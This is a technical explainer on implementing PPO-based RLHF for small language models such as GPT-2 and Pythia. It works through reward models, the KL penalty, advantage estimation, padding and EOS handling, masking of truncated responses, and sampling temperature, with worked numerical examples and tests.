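# Implementation pitfalls in PPO-based RLHF for small language models

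## What a student builds: the models and one training iteration

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write text that people prefer. Given the tokens (words or pieces of words) so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Ordinary training teaches it to imitate its training text. In RLHF, the model writes whole responses, a second model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Lambert recalls in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that ChatGPT was widely known to use a variant of proximal policy optimization (PPO), and that many early projects built on that choice.

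Students often write this training loop from scratch for a small language model, from GPT-2 (released by OpenAI in 2019, with 124 million parameters in its smallest version) to models with a few billion parameters. The equations fit on a page, but mistakes are hard to notice because incorrect code usually still runs and produces loss curves much like those of correct code. Lambert opens his course lecture on implementation by saying that the hardest bugs are silent mistakes, such as wrong masking and mismatched array shapes, and that errors in the mathematics are less of a concern.

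### From a pretrained model to a score

RLHF usually takes three steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the pretrained model on examples of good responses, using the same next-token objective as in pretraining. For the summarization task that has become a standard test, the examples are 116,722 Reddit posts with human-written summaries from the TL;DR dataset.

The next step produces the reward model. People compare two responses to one prompt and pick the better. A copy of the fine-tuned model, with a new output layer that returns a single number, then trains on those choices. The number is the score. For one pair the loss is

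loss = −log σ( score(x, y₁) − score(x, y₂) )

where x is the prompt, y₁ the response that the person preferred, y₂ the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If both responses get the same score, the loss is 0.69. A lead of one point for the preferred response brings it down to 0.31. Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so training leaves the zero point of the scale arbitrary, and implementations normalize the scores afterwards.

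At small sizes these scores are rough. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) found that a reward model with 1 billion parameters gave the higher score to the response humans preferred in 63% of held-out pairs, compared with 69% for a model with 6.9 billion. The held-out set is hard because much of it comes from models not covered by the training pairs. The smaller reward model agreed with GPT-3.5's choices only about 40% of the time, which is worse than chance. A student's PPO loop can therefore be bug-free and still make the text worse, because it trains the policy to produce whatever the reward model scores highly.

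Reinforcement learning is the last step, and the one this subject is mostly about.

### Four models, two of them frozen

The model being trained, called the policy, starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model. A second copy, the reference policy, stays frozen for the whole run and is used to measure how far the policy has drifted. The reward model is frozen too. The fourth model, the value function, is trained alongside the policy to predict at each token how much reward is still to come.

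The fourth model, the value function, can be part of the policy or a separate network, depending on the implementation. OpenAI's 2019 implementation gives the policy a value head, a small output layer on top of the policy's network. Huang and colleagues instead train a separate value network, which they initialize from the reward model's weights. De Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Without Critics?*, count four models in memory for typical PPO training and note that the policy and value function may share parameters to save memory. The trained models need the most memory because each also requires gradients and optimizer state. The frozen models only run forward passes, so they can be kept off the GPU. Huang and colleagues moved the reference policy and reward model to ordinary memory for their largest runs.

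The one exception to freezing the reward model comes from Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019). During some of the runs in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, they kept collecting human comparisons and retrained the reward model 19 times. Their released code leaves this out, and a student can too.

### What PPO maximizes

For a prompt x and a response y, the quantity to maximize is

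R(x, y) = score(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

Here π(y|x) is the probability the policy assigns to the whole response, π_ref(y|x) is the probability the reference policy assigns to it, and β is a coefficient the programmer sets. The log term, averaged over responses the policy generates, equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which gives the KL penalty its name.

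Ziegler and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy's output varied and within the range of text where the reward model's scores are meaningful. In their style experiments, they also relied on it for part of the task, keeping the text coherent and on topic, because people judged only the style of a continuation.

### One iteration on three tokens

Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) contains an example small enough to follow by hand. GPT-2's tokenizer splits the text "usually, he would" into four tokens with IDs 23073, 11, 339 and 561. Here, the prompt is [23073], "usually", and the response is [11, 339, 561], ", he would".

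An iteration starts with the policy generating a response to each prompt in a batch (512 prompts in the summarization runs of Huang and colleagues), sampling each token from its own predicted probabilities. The reward model then takes each prompt together with its response and returns a score for the response, 0.4 in the example.

Next the code runs the policy and the reference policy over the finished text and records the log probability that each assigns to every response token. The prompt token is left out because the policy did not generate it. Plain GPT-2, the reference policy here, gives the three response tokens log probabilities of −3.3213, −4.9980 and −3.8690, which are probabilities of 3.6%, 0.7% and 2.1%. In the first iteration of a run, the policy is identical to the reference policy, so the two lists match exactly. Suppose that after some training the policy generates the same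 response again, and its log probabilities are now −3.6528, −5.0406 and −3.2339. The comma has become less likely and "would" more likely. The sampled tokens, these log probabilities and the value function's predictions make up the rollout, which stays fixed until the next iteration.

The log of a product is a sum of logs, so the penalty on the whole response splits into one piece per token. Write aₜ for the t-th response token and sₜ for everything before it, prompt included. The reward for token t is

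rₜ = −β [ log π(aₜ|sₜ) − log π_ref(aₜ|sₜ) ]

and the last token receives the score on top. (The log difference on a sampled token is only one of several ways to estimate the KL divergence.) With β at 0.15, the numbers come out as follows. The values are invented for illustration; the log probabilities and the score come from Hugging Face's post, which prints the rewards without the minus sign.

| | "," (11) | " he" (339) | " would" (561) |
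|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability, reference policy | −3.3213 | −4.9980 | −3.8690 |
| Log probability, policy | −3.6528 | −5.0406 | −3.2339 |
| Difference | −0.3315 | −0.0426 | 0.6351 |
| Reward | 0.0497 | 0.0064 | 0.3047 |
| Value (invented) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Advantage | 0.1696 | 0.0209 | −0.1953 |

The three rewards add up to 0.361, which is the score (0.4) minus 0.15 times the summed difference (0.261). A student can run the same check on any response in a real batch.

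### From rewards to advantages

The reward row alone is a poor guide to which tokens deserve credit, because nearly all of it sits on the last token. The advantage corrects for this. It measures how much better things went after a token than the value function had predicted, and PPO computes it by generalized advantage estimation (GAE). The calculation runs backwards from the end of the response:

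δₜ = rₜ + γ V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Aₜ = δₜ + γλ Aₜ₊₁

V(sₜ) is the value function's prediction before token t appears, and both V and A count as zero after the last token. The discount γ determines how much less a later reward is worth than an immediate one. RLHF uses γ = 1, so later rewards are worth just as much. The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1 and is commonly set to 0.95.

In the example, δ for "would" is 0.3047 − 0.50 = −0.1953, which is also its advantage because no token follows it. For " he", δ is 0.0064 + 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.2064, and adding 0.95 times −0.1953 gives an advantage of 0.0209. The comma's advantage is 0.1696. The last token, "would", gets a negative advantage even though the reward model gave a positive score, because the value function had predicted 0.50 and the reward was only 0.30. The update will make "would" less likely in this context. If the value function is wrong,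 that update is wrong too, and the score curve will not show the error directly.

The advantages depend more on the value function when λ is lower or the response is longer. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) writes GAE as a weighted average of estimates. The first uses only the next reward and relies on the value function for the rest, the second uses two rewards, and so on up to the last, which uses all the rewards received. For the first token of a response with n tokens, that last estimate gets weight λ to the power n − 1. With λ at 0.95, this is 90% for a three-token response, 31% for one of 24 tokens and 7% for one of 53. A poor value function therefore does limited harm on very short responses and a good deal more on a paragraph. Setting λ to 1 leaves the value function's predictions only as a baseline to subtract, but makes the advantages noisier.

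### The update

PPO now adjusts the policy's weights so that tokens with positive advantage become more likely and tokens with negative advantage less likely. It takes several gradient steps on the same rollout, since sampling is slow and throwing a batch away after one step would be wasteful. After the first step, though, the policy is no longer the model that wrote the responses. PPO corrects for this with the probability ratio

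ρₜ = π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_old(aₜ|sₜ)

where π_old is the policy as it stood at rollout time. In code this is the exponential of the difference between the new log probability and the stored one. The policy loss is

L = −mean [ min( ρₜ Aₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₜ ) ]

with the mean running over the response tokens. The clip function cuts off any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, and ε is usually 0.2.

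Taking the minimum makes the clipping one-sided. The token "would", for example, has an advantage of −0.1953, so its loss term favors lowering its probability. If a gradient step lowers its ratio to 0.75, the clipped term (0.8 × −0.1953) is the smaller of the two. That term is constant, so the token contributes no gradient. If the ratio has instead risen to 1.5 because other responses in the batch changed the shared weights, the unclipped term is smaller and the full gradient applies. Lambert goes through each case and shows that the gradient is zero only when the policy has already moved a token past the edge of the clipping range in the desired direction.

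The ratio and the KL penalty are easy to confuse because both compare log probabilities of the same tokens. The penalty compares the current policy with the reference policy, which stays fixed during the run, while the ratio compares it with the policy at rollout time, whose log probabilities the code has to update at every iteration. The reference and rollout policies are the same in the first iteration, so code that mixes them up can look right at first and go wrong later.

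The value function trains at the same time, minimizing the squared difference between its prediction and a fixed target, Aₜ + V(sₜ), computed from the stored rollout. Huang and colleagues give this loss a weight of 0.1 relative to the policy loss. They make four passes over each batch of 512 responses and stop after a million responses, or roughly 1,950 iterations and 7,800 gradient steps. Each new iteration uses fresh prompts and the updated policy.

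### Where the implementation details come from

Papers on RLHF tend to print the equations above and omit most of what makes them work. Three pieces of work supply the rest.

The method in this form comes from Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters on four tasks: continuing book excerpts with positive sentiment or with vivid physical description, and summarizing news articles or Reddit posts. For the continuation tasks, 5,000 human comparisons were enough to train a model whose output people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. The summarization models, trained on 60,000 comparisons, mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. OpenAI released the code, but the public version works only with the 124-million-parameter model.

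Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra went through that code line by line for the October 2023 Hugging Face post. Their version produced nearly identical learning curves on the two style tasks, even though OpenAI's datasets had been partly lost and they had to substitute similar ones. They found training for summarization "time-consuming and brittle" and did not attempt to reproduce those results. One run of the original code took almost four days and cost close to $3,000, on a machine priced at about $31 an hour. The reward went up, but the samples showed that the policy had overfitted.

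In March 2024, Huang and colleagues returned to summarization, this time to reproduce OpenAI's 2020 follow-up study on the Reddit data. They trained Pythia models (an open family from the research group EleutherAI) with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds for each size and the same learning rate throughout. Quality rose with size, and GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the best 6.9B model's summaries to the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. Training was less reliable at 1B, where two runs drifted far from the reference policy and reached higher reward than the others, yet the judge preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. This is probably the most relevant result of the three projects for a student, since 1B is about the size a student can afford to train.

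The write-ups describe different recipes. The 2019 style tasks use responses of exactly 24 tokens, and the code keeps sampling even after the model emits an end-of-sequence (EOS) token, which marks the end of a response. Summaries vary in length, and the position of the EOS token determines where the score is read, so a line that is correct in one codebase can be a bug in the other. Most of the implementation details in the write-ups record what OpenAI's code did, and nobody switched them off to see what would happen. The 2023 post does test the optimizer properly and the scaling of log probabilities informally, and the 2024 paper compares training with and without reward whitening, which rescales the rewards in each batch.

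Hugging Face's training library, TRL, includes *PPO Trainer*, an implementation based on the 2024 paper. Its documentation provides a working run that students can compare with their own, including the commands and logs for a 1B summarizer. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o mini, the summarizer's output won 64.7% of the time, against 33.0% for the model before PPO.

### Where PPO stands in 2026

Many current projects drop the value function. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO) and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), the policy generates several responses to the same prompt. Each response's advantage is calculated by comparing its score with the others' and is the same for every token. This saves memory and avoids training a value function, which, according to Lambert, researchers have no established way to do well. Wei and colleagues write that open-source developers largely gave up value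 functions after the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 succeeded with GRPO, but that interest has since revived. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), for example, reports that methods with a value function learn more from each sample. In more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, Wei and colleagues found that PPO generally performed better with small batches, while GRPO matched or overtook it with large ones. On mathematics problems with a 3B model, the best PPO variant led by 1.9 to 2.7 points at batches of 4 and 16 responses, and GRPO led or tied at batches of 1,024 or more. These results are mildly encouraging for a student using PPO on one GPU. However, the rewards came from checking whether answers were correct, and the value function was pretrained and saw the solutions, so the results provide little direct evidence about RLHF with a learned reward model. Library support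 for PPO is mixed. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) lists trainers for RLOO and GRPO among its stable parts, but not PPO. PPO is in the experimental part, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* warns that anything there may change or be removed in any release without notice. OpenRLHF and veRL also offer PPO, and both were under active development when Hugging Face compared them in March 2026.

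## Padding, end-of-sequence tokens and where the score is read

The three-token example had one prompt and one response, so its arrays contained only real tokens. In a batch, prompts and responses differ in length, so the code adds padding tokens to make every row the same length. This padding should not change any probability, value or score.

### Left for generation, right for training

A language model samples each new token from its output at the last position of a row. If a short prompt is padded on the right, the model has to continue from a meaningless padding token. GPT-2 then produces gibberish even when its position indices are correct, according to a reply in the Hugging Face forum thread *Batch generation with GPT2*. With padding on the left, every prompt in the batch ends in the same column and the response follows directly.

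For training, right padding is safer. GPT-style models are causal, so the output at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it. Padding at the end of a row therefore cannot affect the output at any real token, even without the attention mask (the array of ones and zeros that marks which tokens are real). Huang and colleagues (2024) join prompt and response and pad on the right for supervised fine-tuning and for reward-model training, where rows are 638 tokens long. They pad the PPO prompts on the left, to 512 tokens.

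PPO both generates and trains, so learners are often unsure which side to pad. In the forum question *What is the most suitable padding strategy for PPOTrainer?*, one learner gives the case for each side and leans towards the left. In practice a PPO row has padding at both ends, because the prompt is left-padded to 512 tokens and the response is right-padded to 53. The reward model was trained on right-padded rows but now receives rows with padding on the left. Huang and colleagues measured the effect on the 6.9B reward model's scores and found an average difference of about −0.0005 on the fine-tuning data. Scores for single responses may differ by more, since positive and negative differences can cancel in an average, but the model's scores have a standard deviation of about 1.9, and the paper calls the effect negligible.

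Left padding is a convention of Hugging Face's transformers library, not a requirement of PPO. NVIDIA's NeMo RL library uses right padding throughout and stores the length of each sequence with the tokens, according to *Padding in NeMo RL*. Anyone moving code between the two libraries has to change every line that depends on the padding side.

Huang and colleagues shorten prompts over 512 tokens by dropping the last paragraph of the Reddit post, because simply cutting at 512 tokens would remove the final "TL;DR:" that cues the model to summarize. In their example, this shortens the prompt from 519 tokens to 449. They also leave no space after the colon and put one at the start of the response, because GPT-style tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it.

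### Position indices

GPT-2 adds a learned vector to each token according to its position in the row. If the forward pass receives no position indices, the library counts from the left edge, padding included, and a 200-token post in a 512-token row starts at position 312 instead of 0. The attention mask contains what the code needs to correct this:

position = running total of the mask − mask

For the mask [0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1], the running total is [0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4]. Subtracting the mask gives [0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3], so the first real token gets position 0. The padding also gets 0, which is harmless because the attention mask hides it from the real tokens.

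The position formula works wherever the padding is. OpenAI's 2019 code can put padding between the prompt and the response, as in [23073, PAD, PAD, 11, 339, 561]. The mask is then [1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1] and the positions are [0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3]. In the 2023 post, Huang and colleagues moved the padding to the left, passed in the computed positions, and got the same outputs at all four real tokens to about three decimal places.

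The library's generate function is an exception. It calculates positions from the attention mask, as the contributor who announced the change explains in *Batch generation with GPT2*, so the student passes it the mask and leaves the positions out. Huang and colleagues' sample code includes a commented-out line that passes the positions, with a note that generation collapsed when the line was active. This is probably because indices made by hand cover only the prompt, while generation needs a new one for every token. During training, nothing calculates the positions automatically, because GPT-2's ordinary forward pass does not use the mask to number them, as another participant in *Batch generation with GPT2* points out.

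If the training pass omits the position indices, the model samples with correct positions but computes log probabilities with shifted ones. The KL penalty in the first iteration is still exactly zero, because the reference policy has the same fault. The error may show up in the probability ratio, which should be 1 before the first gradient step but will differ if the training pass pads a row to a different length than the rollout pass did.

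The effect of this error also depends on the model. Pythia uses rotary embeddings, which encode the distance between tokens rather than their absolute positions, so shifting a whole row changes the output only by rounding error. Code with this bug can therefore work on Pythia and fail on GPT-2. Padding in the middle of a row changes the distances between tokens and harms both models.

Adding a separate padding token to GPT-2's tokenizer gives it ID 50257, one past the end of the model's embedding table, so looking it up causes an error. Huang and colleagues avoid this by computing the mask first, then replacing the padding IDs with 0 and letting the mask hide them. In Pythia's tokenizer, 0 is the ID of the EOS token, so any later code that searches the altered row for EOS will find false matches. The generate function also returns the prompt in this altered form, so it is safer to keep only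 the new tokens from its output and attach them to the original prompt.

### The output at one position scores the next token

A language model's output at index t predicts the token at index t + 1. Here is the earlier example as a full PPO row, with two padding tokens on each side and an EOS token at the end of the response.

| Index | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
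| Token | PAD | PAD | 23073 | 11 | 339 | 561 | EOS | PAD | PAD |
| Attention mask | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Position | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Output here gives log probability and value for | – | – | 11 | 339 | 561 | EOS | – | – | – |
| Response mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward model's score | – | – | – | – | – | – | read here | – | – |

The log probability of token 11, at index 3, comes from the output at index 2, the last token of the prompt. With a prompt of P columns, the code takes the outputs from index P − 1 through the second-to-last column. Lambert writes out the same shift step by step in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 4*. The shift also applies to the value function, since V(sₜ) is predicted before token t appears. It does not apply to the reward model, whose score should come from a position where the model has processed the whole response,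 including EOS.

Without the shift, the code scores the token at index 3 with the output at index 3, which gives the probability that a second comma follows the first. Every model in the loop has the same error, so the KL penalty still starts at zero and the ratio at one. A positive advantage then raises the probability that a token repeats itself, and the policy may begin to repeat tokens. Checking the log-probabilities against known values reveals the error; plain GPT-2 should give −3.3213, −4.9980 and −3.8690 for the three word tokens.

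### Averages over responses of unequal length

The response mask in the table is 1 on the tokens the policy generated, including EOS, and 0 elsewhere. EOS belongs in the mask because the policy generates it to end the response, and the score is added to its reward. The verl documentation defines its mask the same way, with zeros starting at the token after EOS. If the mask stops one token earlier, EOS is left out of the policy loss, so generating it gets no training signal.

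The score also has to be added at the column of the response's last non-padding token. Code that always adds it to the last column works only for responses that fill the block. For shorter responses, the score lands in the padding. If GAE's backward pass then runs through the padding with the values set to zero, the score shrinks by a factor of λ at each column. With λ at 0.95 and 30 columns of padding, about 21% of the score reaches the EOS token. To handle padded rows, *get_rewards_ppo* in PyTorch's torchtune library takes the indices of the valid positions as an argument.

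Every mean in the loss also needs the mask, so that it sums over real response tokens and divides by their number. If a response has 20 tokens in a 53-column block, a plain mean over the block with the padding terms set to zero gives 38% of the correct value, and the percentage is lower for shorter responses. If the padding terms are not zero, they add gradients for tokens that aren't part of the response. Any variance the code calculates needs the same masking.

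Even with a correct mask, the implementer must choose how to weight the responses. Dividing the batch's total loss by its total token count gives a 50-token response five times the weight of a 10-token one. Averaging within each response first gives the two responses equal weight, so each token in the shorter one counts five times as much. The policy loss given earlier uses the mean over tokens. Either choice is defensible, but code that takes the token mean of each small group of responses and then averages those means computes neither exactly.

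### Why EOS should not double as padding

GPT-2 has no padding token. Its pretraining data was one long stream of texts separated by EOS tokens and cut into blocks of equal length, so no block needed padding. The usual workaround is to set the padding token to the EOS token. Huang and colleagues advise against this in their 2024 paper, and they use a separate padding token in both write-ups.

Take the response part of the row in the table:

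[11, 339, 561, EOS, PAD, PAD]

To locate the score, the code finds the first padding token and steps back by one. Here the first padding token is at index 4, so the code reads the score at index 3, the EOS token. If PAD and EOS are the same token, the first match is at index 3, and the code reads the score at index 2, on the word "would". The reward model's loss used only its output at EOS, so the model was never trained to produce a meaningful score at index 2.

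Reading the score at the wrong token can give a plausible number. Huang and colleagues print the outputs of a 1B reward model along a summary that ends "leave me alone?". The early tokens get values between −4.5 and −7, "alone" gets −1.83, the question mark 0.24 and the EOS token 0.65. Reading one token early would give 0.24 instead of 0.65, and a student would have no reason to suspect an error. In all the pairs they looked at, from every policy and reward model, the outputs at non-EOS tokens were almost always negative. If nearly all the scores in a batch are well below zero, that is a reason to check the index, although a poor policy can produce such scores even when the index is correct.

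The search should also cover only the response. The full row starts with padding, so searching all of it finds a match at index 0, and stepping back one position gives −1. In Python, −1 refers to the last element, which is also padding for any response that ended early.

It matters most that PPO reads the score at the same position used to train the reward model. A student who trains a reward model with EOS as padding and later reads the score by the same rule will at least get consistent scores. A mismatch is most likely with a downloaded reward model. Even descriptions of OpenAI's 2020 code disagree about the position. The 2023 post says the code reads the score one token before EOS, while the 2024 paper says it reads the score at the EOS token. The training code for the particular reward model shows which position to use.

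The second harm occurs earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. Training code excludes padding from the loss. If EOS is also the padding token, the real EOS token at the end of each example is excluded too, so the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues write that a model trained this way often keeps generating summary text without ending, and that this could contribute to RLHF models' tendency to write longer outputs. PPO can't easily teach the model to stop, because a response mask that identifies padding the same way also drops the EOS token.

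Both problems come from inferring the mask from token IDs. Code that records the length of each response, as NVIDIA's library does, can use any token as padding. For a student, though, a separate padding token is usually simpler.

### What to do when no EOS appears

A response that reaches the length limit without an EOS token has no position where the score means anything. The procedure in the 2024 paper, which the authors call the EOS trick, deals with this in four steps:

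1. Sample a fixed number of tokens for every prompt (53 with Pythia's tokenizer, enough for the longest human summary), continuing even after an EOS token.
2. Find the first EOS token in each response and replace everything after it with padding.
3. Run the reward model on the result and read the score at the EOS token.
4. If a response contains no EOS token, discard its score and use −1.

Huang and colleagues noticed that summaries from OpenAI's 2020 model always ended with EOS within 48 GPT-2 tokens, and they "suspect" that a fixed score of −1 was one of the causes. Their own models also learned to end every summary. They did not run a version without the fixed score, so we don't know how much of that came from the score and how much from fine-tuning with a proper EOS token.

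Text sampled after the EOS token is wasted, so stopping there gives the same training data with less computation. Sampling to full length only keeps the arrays rectangular. The Transformers library stops at EOS by default. The 2023 post found that turning this off in the settings passed to the generate function had no effect because the model's own configuration took precedence, so the setting had to be changed on the model. A student who samples past EOS and forgets to discard the extra tokens trains the policy on unrelated text after the summary.

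The 2019 rule looks similar but uses punctuation. On the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, the code looks for a period between token 16 and token 24, the last token. If it finds one, it replaces everything after it with padding and scores the result. If not, the score is −1. Ziegler and colleagues call this a crude approximation to the end of a sentence, meant to make the texts easier for people to judge. Because the rule ignores EOS, a summarization policy trained under it would get −1 for a good 12-token summary.

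The 2019 code reads the score from the last column, even when truncation has put padding there. This works because OpenAI's model code repeats the output of the last real token at every padding position after it. In the outputs printed in the 2023 post, for example, the two padding positions after "usually" have the same numbers as "usually" itself. The Transformers library doesn't repeat outputs this way, so reading the last column of a truncated response there gives a meaningless score.

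Hugging Face's PPO trainer uses a third version of the missing-EOS penalty, which subtracts a constant from the score instead of replacing the score as the 2024 paper does. With a penalty of 1, an unfinished response with a raw score of 0.5 ends up at −0.5, compared with −1 under replacement. The result after subtraction still depends on the raw score, even though that score comes from a position where the reward model had no training. Whether a constant of 1 is large enough in either version depends on the scale of the scores. The trainer truncates at EOS only if the student sets a stop token, and the default is none.

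### Newer evidence on unfinished responses

Since 2025, researchers training models to reason have studied the same problem at much greater lengths, where a response may run to 8,000 or 32,000 tokens before the limit cuts it off. An unfinished solution might have been on its way to a correct answer, so a penalty can punish good work. The alternative is to mask it, leaving it out of the update altogether. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, made this common. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes its rule as a factor of 1 for responses that contain EOS and 0 for the others, and adds a softer version that subtracts

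λ · max(0, (length − safe length) / (maximum length − safe length))

from the reward, where λ is the size of the penalty (unrelated to the λ in GAE). With λ at 1, a maximum of 53 tokens and a safe length of 43, a 48-token summary would lose 0.5 and a 53-token one the full point.

Results on masking truncated responses are mixed, and the length limit explains much of the disagreement. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that masking helped in the first training stage, which had an 8,000-token limit, but that a negative reward for unfinished responses worked better in the last stage, at 32,000. The Skywork-OR1 project had seen no clear benefit from masking even at 8,000. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found a substantial gain at 8,000, but at 20,000 masking mainly removed unproductive samples, and the models tended to write longer responses. Among instruction-tuned models, a growing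 share of the overlong samples were endless repetition. In the smallest of these experiments, with a 1.5B model, *Enhancing Large Language Models through Structured Reasoning* (2025) reports that truncated outputs caused large swings in the gradient and that masking them steadied training.

*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) found that masking more of the truncated responses made outputs grow faster towards the length limit and reduced their diversity. When all of them were masked, performance rose quickly and then declined. Training was most stable with a conditional mask, which excludes a truncated response from the update only if it meets requirements such as not being wrong and not repeating itself.

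None of these four studies settles what to do with a value function, which Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) examine in *EasyPPO*. They trained a 9B model on programming problems with a 32,768-token limit and compared three settings: no masking, masking for both the policy and the value function, and masking for the policy alone. Without masking, the reward collapsed repeatedly. With masking for both, the reward of finished responses rose, but the share of unfinished ones approached 100% and the overall reward stayed low. Masking for the policy alone was the most stable, although truncation spiked and the reward dropped near step 160.

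An example with invented numbers shows why masking both goes wrong. Suppose the policy finishes 90% of its responses to a prompt, with an average score of 1.0, and unfinished ones get −1. The true average is 0.9 × 1.0 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8. A value function trained on every response learns to predict 0.8, so finished responses have an average advantage of +0.2 and the update makes finishing more likely. If the value function is trained only on finished responses, it predicts 1.0, so their average advantage is zero and the update no longer favors finishing. A policy that finished only 10% of its responses, with an average score of 1.2 on those, would even look like an improvement, although its true average is −0.78.

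Zhou and colleagues prove the general version. If the value function accurately predicts the average reward R of finished responses, the expected gradient with both masked is the gradient of that average, E[R | finished], so the objective no longer depends on how often the policy finishes. The proof treats a response as a single action and leaves out clipping and the KL penalty, but their runs on mathematics problems were consistent with it. They plot one run per method in their main comparison, so the size of the differences is uncertain.

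For a student summarizing Reddit posts, this favors the older rule of giving unfinished responses a fixed low score. The 53-token limit leaves room for every reference summary in the data, so a response that overruns it has failed at the task, much like the repetitive samples at 20,000 tokens. The fixed score trains the policy to stop and gives the value function a target for every response. If a student masks unfinished responses, the mask should apply only to the policy loss.

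### Tests to run before training

The basic test is whether padding changes the model's outputs. With dropout off and 32-bit arithmetic, GPT-2's log probabilities for the last three of the four tokens [23073, 11, 339, 561] should agree to several decimal places whether the tokens are run alone, with two padding tokens on the left, or with twenty. They should also match the values given above to the same precision. The reward model should likewise return the same score each time. The test must include a row with no padding, because two rows with equal padding can share the same error.

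Low-precision arithmetic makes the test hard to interpret. A Hugging Face user's *Bug Report* compares padded and unpadded outputs for a model that handles both text and images. For text-only prompts, the largest difference was about 0.5 to 0.66 at every padding length, which the user treats as normal. Only prompts with an image gave badly wrong outputs. Bfloat16, the 16-bit format common in training, can represent magnitudes between 64 and 128 only in steps of 0.5. Some of GPT-2's raw outputs in the example are around −111, so a single rounding step is about as large as the text-only differences in the report.

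A second test replaces the padding with random valid token IDs, leaves the masks unchanged, and recomputes the losses. If any loss changes by more than rounding error, a mask is missing somewhere. Running the test separately on the padding before the prompt and the padding after EOS helps locate the problem.

A greedily generated response, in which the model always takes the most probable token, can be used to check the one-position shift. When the finished row is run through the training pass, the token at every response position should be the one that the shifted output ranks first. Near-ties in low precision can cause occasional mismatches, but omitting the shift causes them at almost every position.

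The documentation for *truncate_sequence_at_first_stop_token* in PyTorch's torchtune library includes examples that can be used to test truncation. With 2 and 869 as stop tokens, the row [869, 30, 869] should keep its first token and lose the other two. The row [13, 30, 5] has no stop token and should come back unchanged, and [13, 2, 20] should lose only the 20. A student can add one case with an EOS token in the first position and another with it in the last, where off-by-one errors are most likely.

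One useful check is to print the token at the index where the code reads each score, which should be EOS for every response that finished. Printing a few full responses with the special tokens visible is just as useful. In Hugging Face's sample log, for example, the summaries end with one EOS token followed by padding. Hugging Face's trainer also logs the number of EOS tokens generated. If that number is near zero at the start of a run, the problem is probably in supervised fine-tuning, since PPO has not yet had time to change anything.

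## Generation settings and the log probabilities they imply

Code with correct masks and indices scores the right tokens, but it can still give them the wrong probabilities, because the settings passed to the generate function change the distribution the tokens are sampled from. PPO's log probabilities must describe that changed distribution. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) includes this rule in its reinforcement learning procedure, where the stored probabilities reflect every change made during sampling and the rescaling that follows.

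### Temperature

A language model's last layer outputs one raw number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Sampling at temperature T divides every logit by T first, so a temperature below 1 moves probability towards the likeliest tokens. Here is the effect on a vocabulary of three tokens:

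| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability at temperature 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Probability at temperature 0.7 | 0.771 | 0.185 | 0.044 |
| Log probability at temperature 1 | −0.408 | −1.408 | −2.408 |
| Log probability at temperature 0.7 | −0.260 | −1.689 | −3.117 |

The PPO trainer from Hugging Face samples at temperature 0.7 by default, so the code has to divide the logits by 0.7 everywhere it computes log probabilities. This applies to the policy, both during rollouts and in every training pass, and to the reference policy. The value function and the reward model do not output token probabilities, so the division does not apply to them.

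The division by temperature is easy to omit when combining code from two sources. For example, the log-probability function in the RLHF Book lecture applies the softmax to the raw logits, which is correct only at temperature 1. If the sampler is set to 0.7, the function returns the wrong log probabilities.

To see what the error does, suppose every sampled token gets an advantage of +1. No token did better than any other, so the update should average out to zero. Raising the log probability of a sampled token pushes its own logit up by one minus its probability, and pushes every other logit down by that token's probability. Averaged over many samples, the push on each logit is therefore

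how often the sampler draws the token − the probability the code computes for it

This difference is zero when the two match. If the sampler runs at temperature 0.7 and the code doesn't divide the logits by 0.7, the difference is 0.771 − 0.665 = +0.106 for A, −0.060 for B and −0.046 for C. The policy's probability of A rises even though A's advantage is no higher than that of B or C. A constant negative advantage has the opposite effect. PPO code usually subtracts the batch's mean advantage, which removes an offset shared by the whole batch but not one confined to certain positions.

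In an informal test for the 2023 post, Huang and colleagues left out the division and found that the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse. They give no figures or explanation. The drift towards likely tokens may be part of the reason, but the test is little evidence of how large the damage usually is.

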